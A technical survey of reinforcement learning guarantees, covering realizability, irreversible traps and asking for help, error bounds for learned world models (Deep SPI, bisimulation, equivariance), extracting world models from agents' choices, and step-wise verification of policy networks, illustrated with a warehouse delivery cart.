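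All these results assume realizability, meaning that the true model or value function is in the class that the agent considers. The cart's engineers could refute this assumption by finding data that no member of the class fits, but they couldn't confirm it, because it also covers places where the cart has never been. The decision-estimation coefficient depends only on the class, so a mathematician can bound it without any data, but the engineers can't use that bound to check whether their warehouse belongs to the class. Only an environment built to a known design, such as a simulator with 20 hidden states, clearly satisfies the assumption.

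A learner can drop the realizability assumption and seek only the best policy in a chosen set. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) shows that, with a generative model, the amount of data needed depends on the set's spanning capacity, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step of any deterministic environment. A thousand fixed policies can reach at most a thousand pairs, so small sets need little data. But a small set also makes the guarantee weaker, because the best policy in it may still be bad.

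### When the structure is too weak

A class that nearly contains the truth can still be far from giving the guarantee, as Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Suppose that a weighted sum of d features approximates the action values of every policy, with an error of order √(H/d) on a scale from 0 to 1. For H = 100 and a million features, √(H/d) is 1%. The agent may still need a number of runs exponential in H.

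The result holds even in a deterministic environment whose transitions the agent already knows. For example, an agent might face 100 two-way choices in a row, with a reward at the end of only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) paths. Each path can have its own feature vector, almost at right angles to all the others, because a space of d dimensions has room for an enormous number of such vectors. Weights that point along the rewarded path's vector give that path a value of 1 and all others a value near 0, so a good approximation exists wherever the reward is. But the features don't indicate which path is rewarded, so the agent has to search for it.

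*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) studies the case with no approximation error. The optimal action values are exactly linear and the agent has a simulator, but it still needs a number of queries exponential in the smaller of d and H. Each state offers a huge number of actions with nearly perpendicular features. At the last step, the best action is better than the others by an exponentially small margin, which random rewards hide. The margin is large at the first step, but the agent has to search through all the actions to find the right one. The difficulty disappears if the action values of every policy are exactly linear, or if rewards and transitions are both deterministic. An engineer would find it hard to tell which of these cases applies to a real task.

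These are limits on data, so faster computers don't help. Even so, deep reinforcement learning often works. Du and colleagues note that deep Q-networks, which replace the Q-learning table with a neural network, need millions of samples for some Atari games. That is a tiny fraction of the number of possible screens. Such games must have structure that helps the agent learn, but nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to prove that an agent will succeed. According to the tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), practitioners often prefer methods without optimal guarantees because those methods perform better.

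Some recent theory comes closer to practice. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) gives finite-sample guarantees for deep Q-learning when successive samples depend on one another, as they do in a real run, provided the dependence fades over time. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) analyses the fine-tuning of language models, though with policies that score responses by a weighted sum of features. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) compares algorithms on Atari in a low-data setting and with 200 million frames, and finds that rankings from one setting don't reliably carry over to the other. A guarantee about performance with unlimited data is therefore a poor guide to performance with little data.

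### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

An exploration bonus encourages the cart to try every action it knows little about, including driving off the loading dock. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if reaching it causes a loss that grows in proportion to time, whatever the agent does next. In her example, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where every reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in must do badly in at least one of them. More data can't help, because the agent can only tell the environments apart by trying an action that may lead to the trap.

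The guarantees for exploring agents avoid this problem by assumption. Zhang and colleagues restart the agent after every episode, so a wrecked cart is always replaced. Zurek and Chen's bound for long-run average reward is proportional to the diameter, the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect. A trap makes the diameter, and so the bound, infinite. Other researchers compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its present state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent stuck in a trap then counts as optimal. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

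A designer can tell the agent in advance which actions are catastrophic, or give it a safe policy to start from. If nobody can write this knowledge down, the agent can ask for help. Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and about a human advisor. It repeatedly draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it, but acts alone only if, under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, the advisor might take the same action. Otherwise, the advisor acts. The proof assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least some minimum probability of taking the best action. The agent's loss, as a share of the maximum reward, then shrinks like (1−γ)^(1/4), which is slow. With ten hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who picks the best action 10% of the time, the bound falls to 10% only for horizons of over 300 billion steps, even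 if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1.

Kosoy's result also needs a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, but assume that what a mentor would do in one state is nearly right in similar states. Their agent asks for help unless the mentor has already recommended its intended action in a sufficiently similar state. Over T steps, both the number of questions and the reward lost compared with the mentor grow at most like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions of the state. Both therefore eventually become negligible per step. With two dimensions, T^(5/6) falls to 10% of T after a million steps. With ten dimensions, reaching 10% takes 10²² steps, or about 300 million years at a million steps per second. Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as "only barely sublinear" when n is large and suggest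 that data collected in advance could improve it. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two states are, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains an open problem.

Kosoy's work on traps is part of her learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents as a basis for AI alignment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) identifies two further obstacles to regret guarantees for agents that consider very broad classes of environments. First, a simple environment can still be hard to learn. A terminal that gives a reward only after the right 40-digit binary password has a short description and no traps, but finding the password takes on the order of a trillion attempts. The second obstacle is realizability. An agent can plan only with hypotheses that are simple enough to compute with, and these are unlikely to include the real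 world, because it contains other agents as complex as the agent itself.

Her main answer to the realizability problem is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A hypothesis for the cart could fix the chance of slipping on a wet patch and leave open where visitors will walk. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. Such a hypothesis can be true without describing everything, but like an over-approximate model, it can allow so many possibilities that the policy with the best worst case is to stay parked.

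*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the theory of the decision-estimation coefficient to hypotheses of this kind. In one of its examples, a hypothesis makes a prediction about only one recommended action in each state. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a first working implementation, for problems in which the state never changes. These problems contain no traps because no action affects what the agent can do later.

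## Can the error of a deep, learned world model be bounded?

The guarantees for exploring agents assume that the environment belongs to a suitable class, which nobody can confirm for a warehouse seen through a camera. Another option is to train a deep world model by whatever method works, then measure its error on data from the real environment. The losses used in training can serve as this measure, since they are average errors in the predicted rewards and next states. Under some conditions, these losses limit how wrong the model can be about a policy's value. The bounds apply to networks of any size, but only for policies that behave much like the one that gathered the data.

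### States that behave the same

A latent world model gives many observations the same latent state. Two camera images of a warehouse aisle that differ only in lighting can safely share a latent state, but an image with a worker in the aisle needs a different one. Bisimulation is a precise criterion for when states can be treated as the same. Two states are bisimilar if they carry the same labels (such as "collision") and each action, taken in either state, earns the same reward and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. The definition also applies to whole models. If the world model and the warehouse are bisimilar, a policy has the same value in both, and what is proved about one also holds for the other.

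No trained model meets this standard, because a difference of one in a billion in a single probability violates it. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez therefore use a bisimulation distance in *Distillation of RL Policies through Bisimilar Latent Models with Formal Guarantees*. The distance between two states is the largest difference in discounted value across all properties that a chosen logic can express. It is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar.

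Nobody can compute this distance directly for an unknown environment. In 2019, Carles Gelada and colleagues introduced DeepMDP, which bounds a model's error in terms of two training losses. Delgrange and colleagues use the same losses in *Deep SPI*:

L_R = average of |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P = average of W(φP(·|s, a), P̄(·|φ(s), a))

Here φ is the encoder, a bar marks the latent model's version of a quantity, and φP is the true distribution of the encoded next state. The averages are over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the real environment. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a discrete latent space, where any two different states are a distance of 1 apart, W is the total variation distance.

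For a fixed policy, the average error in the value, over the states that the policy visits, is at most

(L_R + γ·K_V·L_P) / (1−γ)

K_V is the most that the latent value can change per unit of latent distance. For a discrete model of the cart, K_V is 100 because returns lie between 0 and 100, so the bound is 100·L_R + 9,900·L_P. These factors are almost the same as those in the simulation lemma, and a bound of 1 point still requires a transition loss of about 0.0001. The bound improves on the lemma because engineers can estimate L_R and L_P, which are averages over real experience, but cannot measure the worst error over all states and actions.

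The average error can be small even when the error in a rarely visited state is large. If the encoder merges two states s₁ and s₂, their values can differ by at most the bound above multiplied by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is the share of time that the policy spends in s. If the cart visits each state once in a million steps, this factor is 2 million. In a continuous space, ξ(s) can be zero for any single state, and the limit is then undefined. So if the cart rarely goes to the edge of the loading dock, the encoder could merge that edge with ordinary floor while barely increasing the losses.

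### Distilling a policy into a model small enough to check

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez use these bounds to verify policies that come from deep reinforcement learning. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a policy with any standard algorithm.
2. Run it in the environment and record the states, actions and rewards.
3. From the recordings, train an encoder with a discrete output, a latent MDP over its latent states, and a distilled policy that chooses actions from the latent state alone.
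4. Run the distilled policy in the real environment and estimate L_R and L_P.
5. Give the latent MDP and the distilled policy to a model checker, a program that explores every state of a finite model and computes the probability that a property holds.

The guarantee covers the distilled policy but not the original network, so the agent has to use the distilled policy, together with the encoder, in the real environment.

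Step 4 needs surprisingly little data. To estimate both losses to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the authors require ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) time steps. At 95% confidence, that is about 22,000 steps for an accuracy of 0.01 and 220 million for 0.0001. This number doesn't depend on the number of states or the size of the network, because estimating two averages is much easier than learning a table of probabilities. The calculation relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which in its usual form requires independent samples. Successive steps of a single run depend on one another, so a cart that records one long shift would need more data.

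A more serious weakness is that the estimate of the transition loss L_P is loose when the environment is random. The procedure averages 1 − P̄(φ(s′)|φ(s), a), the probability that the model did not assign to the latent state that came next, and this average is only an upper bound on L_P. Suppose the cart's wheels slip on 8% of steps and the model correctly assigns probability 0.92 to normal movement and 0.08 to slipping. The average is then 0.92 × 0.08 + 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.147. The true loss is zero, but the computed bound on the value is over 1,400 points on a scale of 100. The procedure can give a useful number only where the latent dynamics are nearly deterministic.

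The same approach covers safety properties. For properties that depend only on labels, such as reaching a collision, the discounted probability in the model differs from the real one by at most γ·L_P/(1−γ) on average. At γ = 0.99 and a loss L_P of 0.0001, this bound is about 1 percentage point. Because of the discounting, a collision late in a shift counts for very little.

The first version of the method, in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021), trained the model as a variational autoencoder. Its objective favours latent states from which the model can reconstruct the next observation, the reward and the action, and penalises gaps between the encoded next state and the predicted one. This training is prone to posterior collapse, in which the latent states stop carrying information about the observations, and preventing collapse slows training.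 *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) instead puts the Wasserstein losses directly into the objective. It distils policies up to 10 times faster, and the distilled policies match and sometimes outperform the originals.

The researchers tested this second version on five standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill, swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a two-link arm, and landing a spacecraft. For each task, they used the latent model to compute the value of a failure property, such as the episode ending before the car reaches its goal. The five values ranged from 0 to 0.07. These values are also discounted, so they aren't failure rates. With γ = 0.99, a policy certain to fail at step 350 would have a value of only 0.03. Turning the values into claims about the real tasks requires adding the bound on the model's error.

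The latent model must also be small enough for the model checker to explore completely. An encoder with a 20-bit output gives about a million latent states, and each extra bit doubles that number.

### Bounds for a policy that keeps changing

A learning agent changes its policy after every batch of data, so the losses it has measured apply to the old policy. In the four-region example, the planner switched to an action that the data barely covered. Deep SPI bounds the model's error for the new policy by limiting how far that policy may move from the old one. SPI stands for "safe policy improvement", an older family of methods that accept an update only if the new policy is unlikely to be much worse. Those methods need to count how often each state-action pair occurs, which an agent that sees images can't do.

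Let π_b be the policy that gathered the data and π̄ the new one. Theorem 2 of Deep SPI states that

|ρ(π̄, M) − ρ(π̄, M̄)| ≤ AEL × (L_R/γ + K_V·L_P) / (1/D − γ)

- ρ is the expected return from the start of an episode, M is the real environment and M̄ is the world model. The left side is therefore the model's error about the new policy.
- L_R and L_P are the two losses, averaged over data from the old policy.
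- K_V equals K_R/(1 − γK_P), where K_R and K_P are the most that the latent model's expected reward and its distribution over next states can change per unit of latent distance under the new policy.
- AEL is the average episode length, in steps, under the old policy.
- D is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between an action's new probability and its old one.

The denominator comes from adding up the error over future steps. The new policy takes each action at most D times as often as the old one, so an error t steps ahead can count up to Dᵗ times as much as it did in the data, while discounting multiplies it by γᵗ. The total is proportional to 1 + γD + (γD)² + …, which is finite only if D is below 1/γ. The episode length appears because the losses are averages over all states, but ρ concerns only the start. An agent with 1,000-step episodes spends a thousandth of its time at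 the start, so an average error of 1 point could mean an error of 1,000 points there.

The theorem also requires that γ is above 1/2, K_P is below 1/γ, every episode eventually ends, and the new policy neither adds nor drops any action. At γ = 0.99, 1/γ is 1.0101, so no action's probability may grow by more than about 1% of its current value per update. Raising it from 1% to 50% takes almost 400 updates. Suppose D is 1.005, episodes last 1,000 steps on average, and the weighted loss L_R/γ + K_V·L_P is 0.001. Then the bound is

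1,000 × 0.001 / (1/1.005 − 0.99) ≈ 199

on a scale of 100. Bringing it down to 1 point requires a weighted loss of 0.000005. With K_V = 100, the transition loss would have to be below 0.00000005.

The bound is much tighter for short tasks. With γ = 0.9, 20-step episodes, D = 1.05 and the same weighted loss, it is 0.38 on a scale of 10.

Theorem 3 turns this into a test for updates. An update's real improvement is at least its improvement in the model minus a penalty, which is the sum of the model's possible errors about the old and new policies. In the cart example the penalty is 299 points, so no update could pass. The appendix adds a version for models with a discrete latent space and losses estimated from samples. With the cart's figures, keeping the sampling error below 1 point with 95% confidence takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ transitions, or 430 years at a million per second.

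Another theorem covers the encoder, and its bound becomes useful much sooner because it doesn't depend on the episode length. At the same weighted loss of 0.001, the values of two states drawn from the old policy's data differ by at most 10 points plus K_V times their latent distance, with probability at least 92%. Two states with very different values are therefore unlikely to be close together in the latent space.

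Delgrange and colleagues illustrate this in a small maze. A junction sends the agent to the top corridor with probability 0.8 and to the bottom one with probability 0.2. At the end of either corridor, moving right earns 1 point. Moving up earns about 5.3 points in the top corridor and loses about 47 in the bottom one. If the agent always moves right, the two end cells have equal value, so an encoder may merge them, but the best policy depends on distinguishing them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, merged the cells and reached a return of about 4.8. The Deep SPI algorithm kept them separate and reached about 8. Both used a latent space of only 256 states.

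### Did the experiments meet the conditions?

Deep SPI modifies PPO, which clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities. Clipping removes the agent's incentive to move the ratio further once it leaves a set range, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. Adding the model losses directly to PPO's objective would undermine the clipping, because training the encoder changes which latent state the policy sees, and therefore its actions. Deep SPI instead subtracts the losses from the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average, and clips the result.

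The main experiment used 57 Atari games, with random repeats of the previous action to make them less predictable. Delgrange and colleagues collected each batch by running 128 copies of a game for 8 steps instead of 8 copies for 128 steps, so that the model saw more varied states. Deep SPI scored higher overall than both PPO and PPO with DeepMDP's losses. Its average transition loss was 0.14 lower than DeepMDP's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.22, while its reward loss was about the same. A Deep SPI run took about an hour, compared with 17 minutes for PPO.

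A variant called DreamSPI tests the world model more directly because its policy learns only from imagined runs of 8 steps. It made progress in several games, but its median score was lower than the other methods' scores. Its latent space has 32 variables with 32 possible values each, or about 10⁴⁸ states, far too many for a model checker to list.

The paper describes these results as retaining the theoretical guarantees. Its own settings show otherwise:

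| Experiment | Discount factor γ | Theorem requires D below | Clipping starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.99 | 1.010 | 1.010 |
| Deep SPI on Atari | 0.99 | 1.010 | 1.1 |
| DreamSPI on Atari | 0.995 | 1.005 | 1.1 |

On Atari, an action's probability could grow by 10% before clipping took effect, ten times what the theorem allows. At that limit, a probability ratio of 1.1, the denominator of the bound is negative, so the theorem gives no bound. The researchers set the clipping to match the theory only in the maze, and even there it discourages larger changes without preventing them. The Atari scores are good evidence that the losses help an agent learn, but they don't show that anyone can bound the error of an Atari world model.

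### Certificates from symmetry

In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) derives a guarantee from symmetry instead of from losses. A model is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its prediction in the same way. For example, rotating the cart and its surroundings by 90 degrees should rotate the predicted path by 90 degrees. Engineers can build this property into a network's architecture, so that it holds exactly, whatever the training data.

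Suppose that the encoder and the predictor are both equivariant, that the real dynamics have the same symmetry, and that the transformation preserves distances in the latent space. Then, for any starting situation x, any number of steps T and any combination w of the symmetries,

Err_T(w·x) = Err_T(x)

when the actions are transformed as well. The proof is short: the prediction and the true outcome both rotate, so the distance between them stays the same. It is enough to check the basic symmetries, because their combinations inherit the property. In one test, checking six of them covered all 64 combinations, and the errors agreed to machine precision.

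The certificate guarantees that the error is the same across symmetric situations, but not that it is small. If the model's prediction is off by 3 metres when the cart faces north, it is also off by 3 metres when the cart faces east. An error bound measured for one heading therefore applies to all four, so only 2,000 of the cart's 8,000 states need to be tested.

The certificate depends on the assumption that the real dynamics are symmetric. A floor that slopes towards a drain breaks the rotational symmetry, and so does a doorway that lets workers in from one side only. If the symmetry is only approximate, the error can differ between symmetric situations, and in a chaotic system this difference grows exponentially. When it doubles every 10 steps, making the initial defect 1,000 times smaller extends the certified horizon by only 100 steps. Wang proves that this logarithmic limit is tight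 in the worst case, and that a model without exact equivariance can't have the exact certificate for every symmetric environment, however much data it has seen.

In simulated pushing tasks, the equivariant model's error stayed the same in every orientation. A baseline seven times larger was competitive in the orientations it had trained on, but its error grew by orders of magnitude elsewhere. In another experiment, on the chaotic Lorenz-96 system with 40 variables, the equivariant network almost perfectly recovered the rates at which small errors grow or shrink (R² of 0.98 to 0.99), while an ordinary network with the same data did worse than a constant guess. Wang then used these rates to decide when a forecaster should take a new measurement, under a fixed budget. Forecasts exceeded the error limit in a median of 10% of steps with the equivariant model's schedule and 63% with the ordinary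 model's. Extra calibration data closed that gap, so the advantage of symmetry here was that it reduced the data needed.

These growth rates are informative only in some systems. In PushT, one of the pushing tasks, they explained almost none of the error over longer runs (R² of 0.02), because errors there neither grow nor shrink exponentially. A driving cart is probably more like PushT than like the weather. Wang also tested existing world models that aren't equivariant, one of each size from the TD-MPC2 family, and found that larger models did not consistently give better estimates of how far ahead they could predict. He describes the work as a proof of principle on one or two graphics processors.

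### What nobody has built yet

Delgrange's 2026 agenda proposes "foundation world models", persistent models that an agent could reuse across tasks, with a measure of reliability for each part. Each of the agenda's four components lacks something important.

The first is a way to turn specifications into rewards, so that an agent that maximises its return also meets its specification. Learning from linear temporal logic, the usual language for such specifications, is intractable in general, and the common alternatives produce structures too large to verify. Delgrange suggests discounted logics, which have PAC guarantees. But few researchers use them, and like the cart's return, they give late collisions little weight.

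The second is verification during learning. Current methods either need an accurate model of the safety-relevant dynamics, need fully known and differentiable dynamics, or fail to scale. Deep SPI offers a theory for updating policies safely, but Delgrange writes that no practical algorithm yet uses the world model to act while keeping the guarantee.

The third component, calibration, concerns the error bounds. Existing estimates are conservative and usually assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. Delgrange wants local bounds that change as the agent learns, so that a verifier could certify the main corridor but not a rarely visited shortcut. An average loss such as L_P can't separate the two because it is a single number for the whole warehouse.

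In the fourth component, a language model writes a new world model for situations that no existing model covers, as a short program in the language of a model checker. The checker tests the program against the specification and returns any counterexample, which the language model uses to revise the program. If a pallet blocks a corridor, the agent could have a new, verifiable map after a few observations. Delgrange lists inconsistent programs, slow verification and accumulating errors as open problems. The checker compares the program only with the specification, so the agent still has to drive to find out whether the new map matches the floor.

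## Does good performance prove that an agent's world model is accurate?

Bounds from training losses require a world model that engineers can run and test. Many agents instead use a single network to turn states and goals into actions, and whatever it has learned about the warehouse is spread across its weights. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent must still encode an accurate model if it does well on a wide enough range of goals. Anyone who can query the agent can recover this model from its choices, without looking inside the network. The theorem bounds the model's error given good performance, whereas the simulation lemma bounds the error in predicted performance given an accurate model.

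### How choices reveal a probability

The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy. It receives goals instead of rewards. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

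An agent has failure rate δ at depth n if, on every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For example, if the best policy achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a 5% failure rate must achieve it at least 57% of the time, not 95%. This δ is unrelated to the δ in PAC guarantees.

Suppose the cart slips on 8% of its crossings of a wet patch, and an engineer wants to find out whether it has learned this. She gives it an either-or goal:

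- Turn left now, then cross the patch 100 times and slip at most k times.
- Turn right now, then cross the patch 100 times and slip more than k times.

The first turn serves only to show which option the cart has picked. With k = 7, the second option is more likely to succeed (55%), so a perfect cart turns right. With k = 8, the first is more likely (59%), so it turns left. The switch at 8 out of 100 gives an estimate of 8%. The engineer needs only the first action for each question, so she can ask them all without letting the cart drive. A binary search over k takes about seven questions.

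An imperfect cart may switch too early or too late, but not by much, because choosing a far less likely option would break the limit on its failure rate. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))]

Each crossing counts as two sub-goals and the first turn as one, so 100 crossings make a goal of depth 201. With a failure rate of 5%, the estimate for the wet patch is off by at most 2.8 percentage points. This error bound shrinks as the depth grows, even for a high failure rate, provided the rate does not rise with depth. Repeating the procedure for every transition recovers the whole model. Richens and colleagues conclude that building a general agent requires learning a world model.

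### Which kind of performance counts

A cart that never misses a delivery can still have an inaccurate world model. It may follow the same few routes every day, in which case we can't learn anything from its choices about the rest of the warehouse. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent's goals concern only the next step, even perfect performance on all such goals puts no limit on any transition probability. For example, if a worker is equally likely to step out whatever the cart does, every action is equally good, and the cart can make the same choice whether that probability is 1% or 90%.

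The goals that do reveal the model require little skill. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) points out that they have no time limit, so after the first turn the cart can drive at random until it has crossed the patch often enough. It only has to judge correctly which of two events is more likely. The theorem therefore holds even for an agent that can't see where it is, as long as the goals refer to the true states. Such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer to observations instead, and all states look the same, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes also warns that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, and delivery goals usually have deadlines.

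The same paper extends the theorem to randomised policies with a failure rate below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always reaches at least half of the best success rate, even though its choices carry no information. For 100 crossings of the wet patch, the bound rises from 2.8 to 4.8 percentage points. The paper also shows that much simpler questions are enough for a deterministic agent. The engineer can ask the cart to choose between slipping on the next crossing and making m crossings in a row without a slip. A perfect cart chooses the run without a slip when m is 30 and the slip when m is 31, so the slip probability is between 7.9% and 8.1%.

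Richens and colleagues tested extraction on agents that badly violated the theorem's assumptions. Their environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents were trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps. At every depth, each agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 100% and the theorem gave no useful bound. The extracted probabilities were still fairly accurate. With goals of depth 50, the mean error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most.

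But these agents were model-based, meaning each learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment shows that questioning can recover a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether a model-free network contains one. For the best-trained agents, the error stopped falling at about 0.031 once the depth reached 200. The remaining error probably came from errors in the agents' own models, which deeper questions can't correct.

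### Certifying one transition at a time

If real agents fail completely on some goals, a theorem that needs a limit on the failure rate for all goals will rarely apply. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect agent can meet such a limit. Suppose an agent's success rate on some goal is 1% below the best possible. If it must achieve that goal N times in a row, returning to the start each time, its success rate falls to 0.99ᴺ of the best possible, which breaks a 5% limit after 6 repetitions and a 50% limit after 69.

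This impossibility result covers only deterministic policies without memory, and it lets the depth grow without limit. The argument also assumes that the agent handles each repetition as it would the single goal, although a new goal may lead it to act differently. Policies without memory also fail at some goals for a simpler reason. If the cart is asked to drive forward in a certain cell and later to turn left in the same cell, it always fails, because without memory it does the same thing there every time. The result doesn't rule out the agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem, because they may use their whole history and the depth is fixed.

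Lu and colleagues respond by certifying single transitions. They have the agent choose between aiming for exactly r occurrences of a transition in n attempts and aiming for exactly r + 1. The two outcomes are equally likely when the transition's probability P is (r+1)/(n+1), so each choice shows whether P is above or below that value. These values are evenly spaced as r varies. Suppose the cart slips on 30% of its crossings of an oily patch. With 50 crossings, a perfect cart would aim for 15 slips rather than 14 or 16. P must then lie between 15/51 and 16/51, and the midpoint gives an estimate of 30.4%.

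For an agent with a failure rate δ below one half on these questions, the error is at most

1 / [2(n+1)(1−2δ)] + δP(1−P) / (1−2δ)

With n = 50, δ = 0.05 and P = 0.3, the two terms are 0.0109 and 0.0117, so the estimate is within about 0.023 of the truth. Lu and colleagues call n the goal depth, but in their construction n counts attempts, and the goals for 50 attempts have 101 sub-goals. At a depth of 101, the bound of Richens and colleagues is 0.066. The published comparison uses the same n in both formulas, which makes the older bound look about 1.4 times looser than it is. The newer bound's second term doesn't shrink as n grows, so in this example the older bound is tighter from about 1,500 attempts onward.

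### The answer as an input

Using either bound requires knowing the failure rate. For the either-or goals of Richens and colleagues, one option always has at least a 50% chance of success, so test runs can measure how often the cart succeeds. Measuring this to within 1 percentage point takes about 10,000 runs, or a million crossings of the wet patch. Counting the slips in those crossings would give the slip probability to within about 0.05 percentage points, whereas the theorem, given a 5% failure rate, guarantees it only to within 2.8 percentage points.

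Test runs can't establish the failure rate on Lu and colleagues' questions. In one of them, the goal is exactly 49 or exactly 50 slips in 50 crossings. Even a perfect cart has only about a 10⁻²⁴ chance of achieving this, so nobody will ever see it succeed. The only practical way to judge the cart's choice is to calculate which option was more likely, which requires knowing the true slip probability.

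Their Algorithm 1 therefore takes that probability as an input. It asks the agent the questions, computes the interval of probabilities for which all the answers would be acceptable at failure rate δ, and issues a certificate if the true value lies in the interval. Lu and colleagues defend this requirement by saying that a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements can often supply the true value for individual transitions. They add that the estimate comes only from the agent's choices, and that the true value serves as an outside reference. They describe the result as a "scoped audit rather than a black-box guarantee", and leave a version that needs only the agent's behaviour to future work.

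That description is reasonable, but it makes the theorem of little use. An engineer who has both the true probability and the agent's estimate can subtract one from the other to get the exact error, which is more informative than a bound. If she has only a measured value of the true probability, she can add its margin of error to the difference. The certificate also doesn't show that the agent performs well, because the algorithm uses only first actions. For example, a cart that made every first turn correctly and then parked would pass with a success rate of zero.

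Without the input, the questions still yield an estimate, but nothing guarantees that it matches the real floor. Lu and colleagues argue that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, there can be a false model in which the same behaviour looks good. Richens and colleagues suggest interpreting the estimate in this situation as a description of the agent's own model. If the agent acts almost optimally according to that model, the same procedure recovers it to within the same bound, even if the model is wrong. This seems the most useful application. Engineers could query the delivery agent about its rarely visited shortcut, find that it chooses as if no forklift ever drove there, and correct it before it takes that route, though they would need to know about the forklifts from some other source.

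Few transitions received a certificate in the experiments. Lu and colleagues trained 10 agents, again with explicit learned models, in a grid world with 20 states and tested 100 randomly chosen transitions. Of these, 23% received a certificate with n = 50 and δ = 0.05, but only 3% did with n = 400 and δ = 0.01. In a maze of 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when the researchers placed both at certified transitions, but it bumped into walls and got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones. This supports the idea that an agent can do a long task well with a model that is accurate only where the task requires it.

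Results from an Atari-based environment with 100 states are harder to reconcile with the theorem. At n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the reported mean error is 0.053, but the bound is below 0.008 for every certified transition. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though the mean may include transitions that failed the test.

### An accurate model can belong to a dangerous agent

All these theorems address whether the agent has an accurate model, not whether it will act safely. The failure rate records only whether the cart achieved its goal, so a cart that knocks over a worker on the way to the wet patch can still have a failure rate of zero. Richens and colleagues also state that they prove the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

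An extracted model could still contribute to a safety proof. Richens and colleagues suggest using such models to check the plans of agents that understand their environment better than their supervisors do. An extracted model could supply the error bound in the argument that limited the cart's collision risk to 4%, but only if its per-step error were at most about 0.003%. For a slip probability of 8% and a failure rate of 5%, the theorem of Richens and colleagues guarantees that accuracy only at a goal depth of about 170 million.

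The guarantee is particularly weak for rare events, because an agent can meet the theorem's conditions while treating an unlikely transition as impossible. If a manoeuvre hits a worker once in a million attempts, the depth must exceed two million before the bound excludes an estimate of zero. Confirming the agent's failure rate on goals of that depth would require the cart to attempt the manoeuvre about a million times in each test run, with a worker in the way.

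## How large a neural policy can be verified one decision at a time?

The cart's engineers also need a proof about the policy, because an accurate world model doesn't make the cart safe. Step-wise verification provides the simplest kind of proof and doesn't need a world model. It checks whether any input in a given set makes the policy network choose a forbidden action. Marzari and colleagues define the problem using a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The policy fails if some x in X gives an output f(x) in Y. For the cart with an obstacle directly ahead, X contains the possible sensor readings, and Y contains every output that gives "drive forward" the highest score.

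Researchers have answered such questions for a network with 138 million parameters, but they still struggle with some networks about 2,000 times smaller. The size of X and the operations inside the network matter at least as much as the number of parameters.

### A policy small enough to check by hand

Suppose the cart measures x, the sideways distance in metres between its centre line and an obstacle ahead, with negative numbers for the left. Its policy network has two hidden units, both ReLUs, which pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero:

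h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5

The output y is the score for driving minus the score for waiting, so the cart drives if y is above 0. Under the rule, the cart must wait whenever the obstacle is within 1 metre of the centre line, so X is the range from −1 to 1. One of the two units is always zero, so y equals |x| − 1.5. On X, y is at most −0.5, so the policy obeys the rule.

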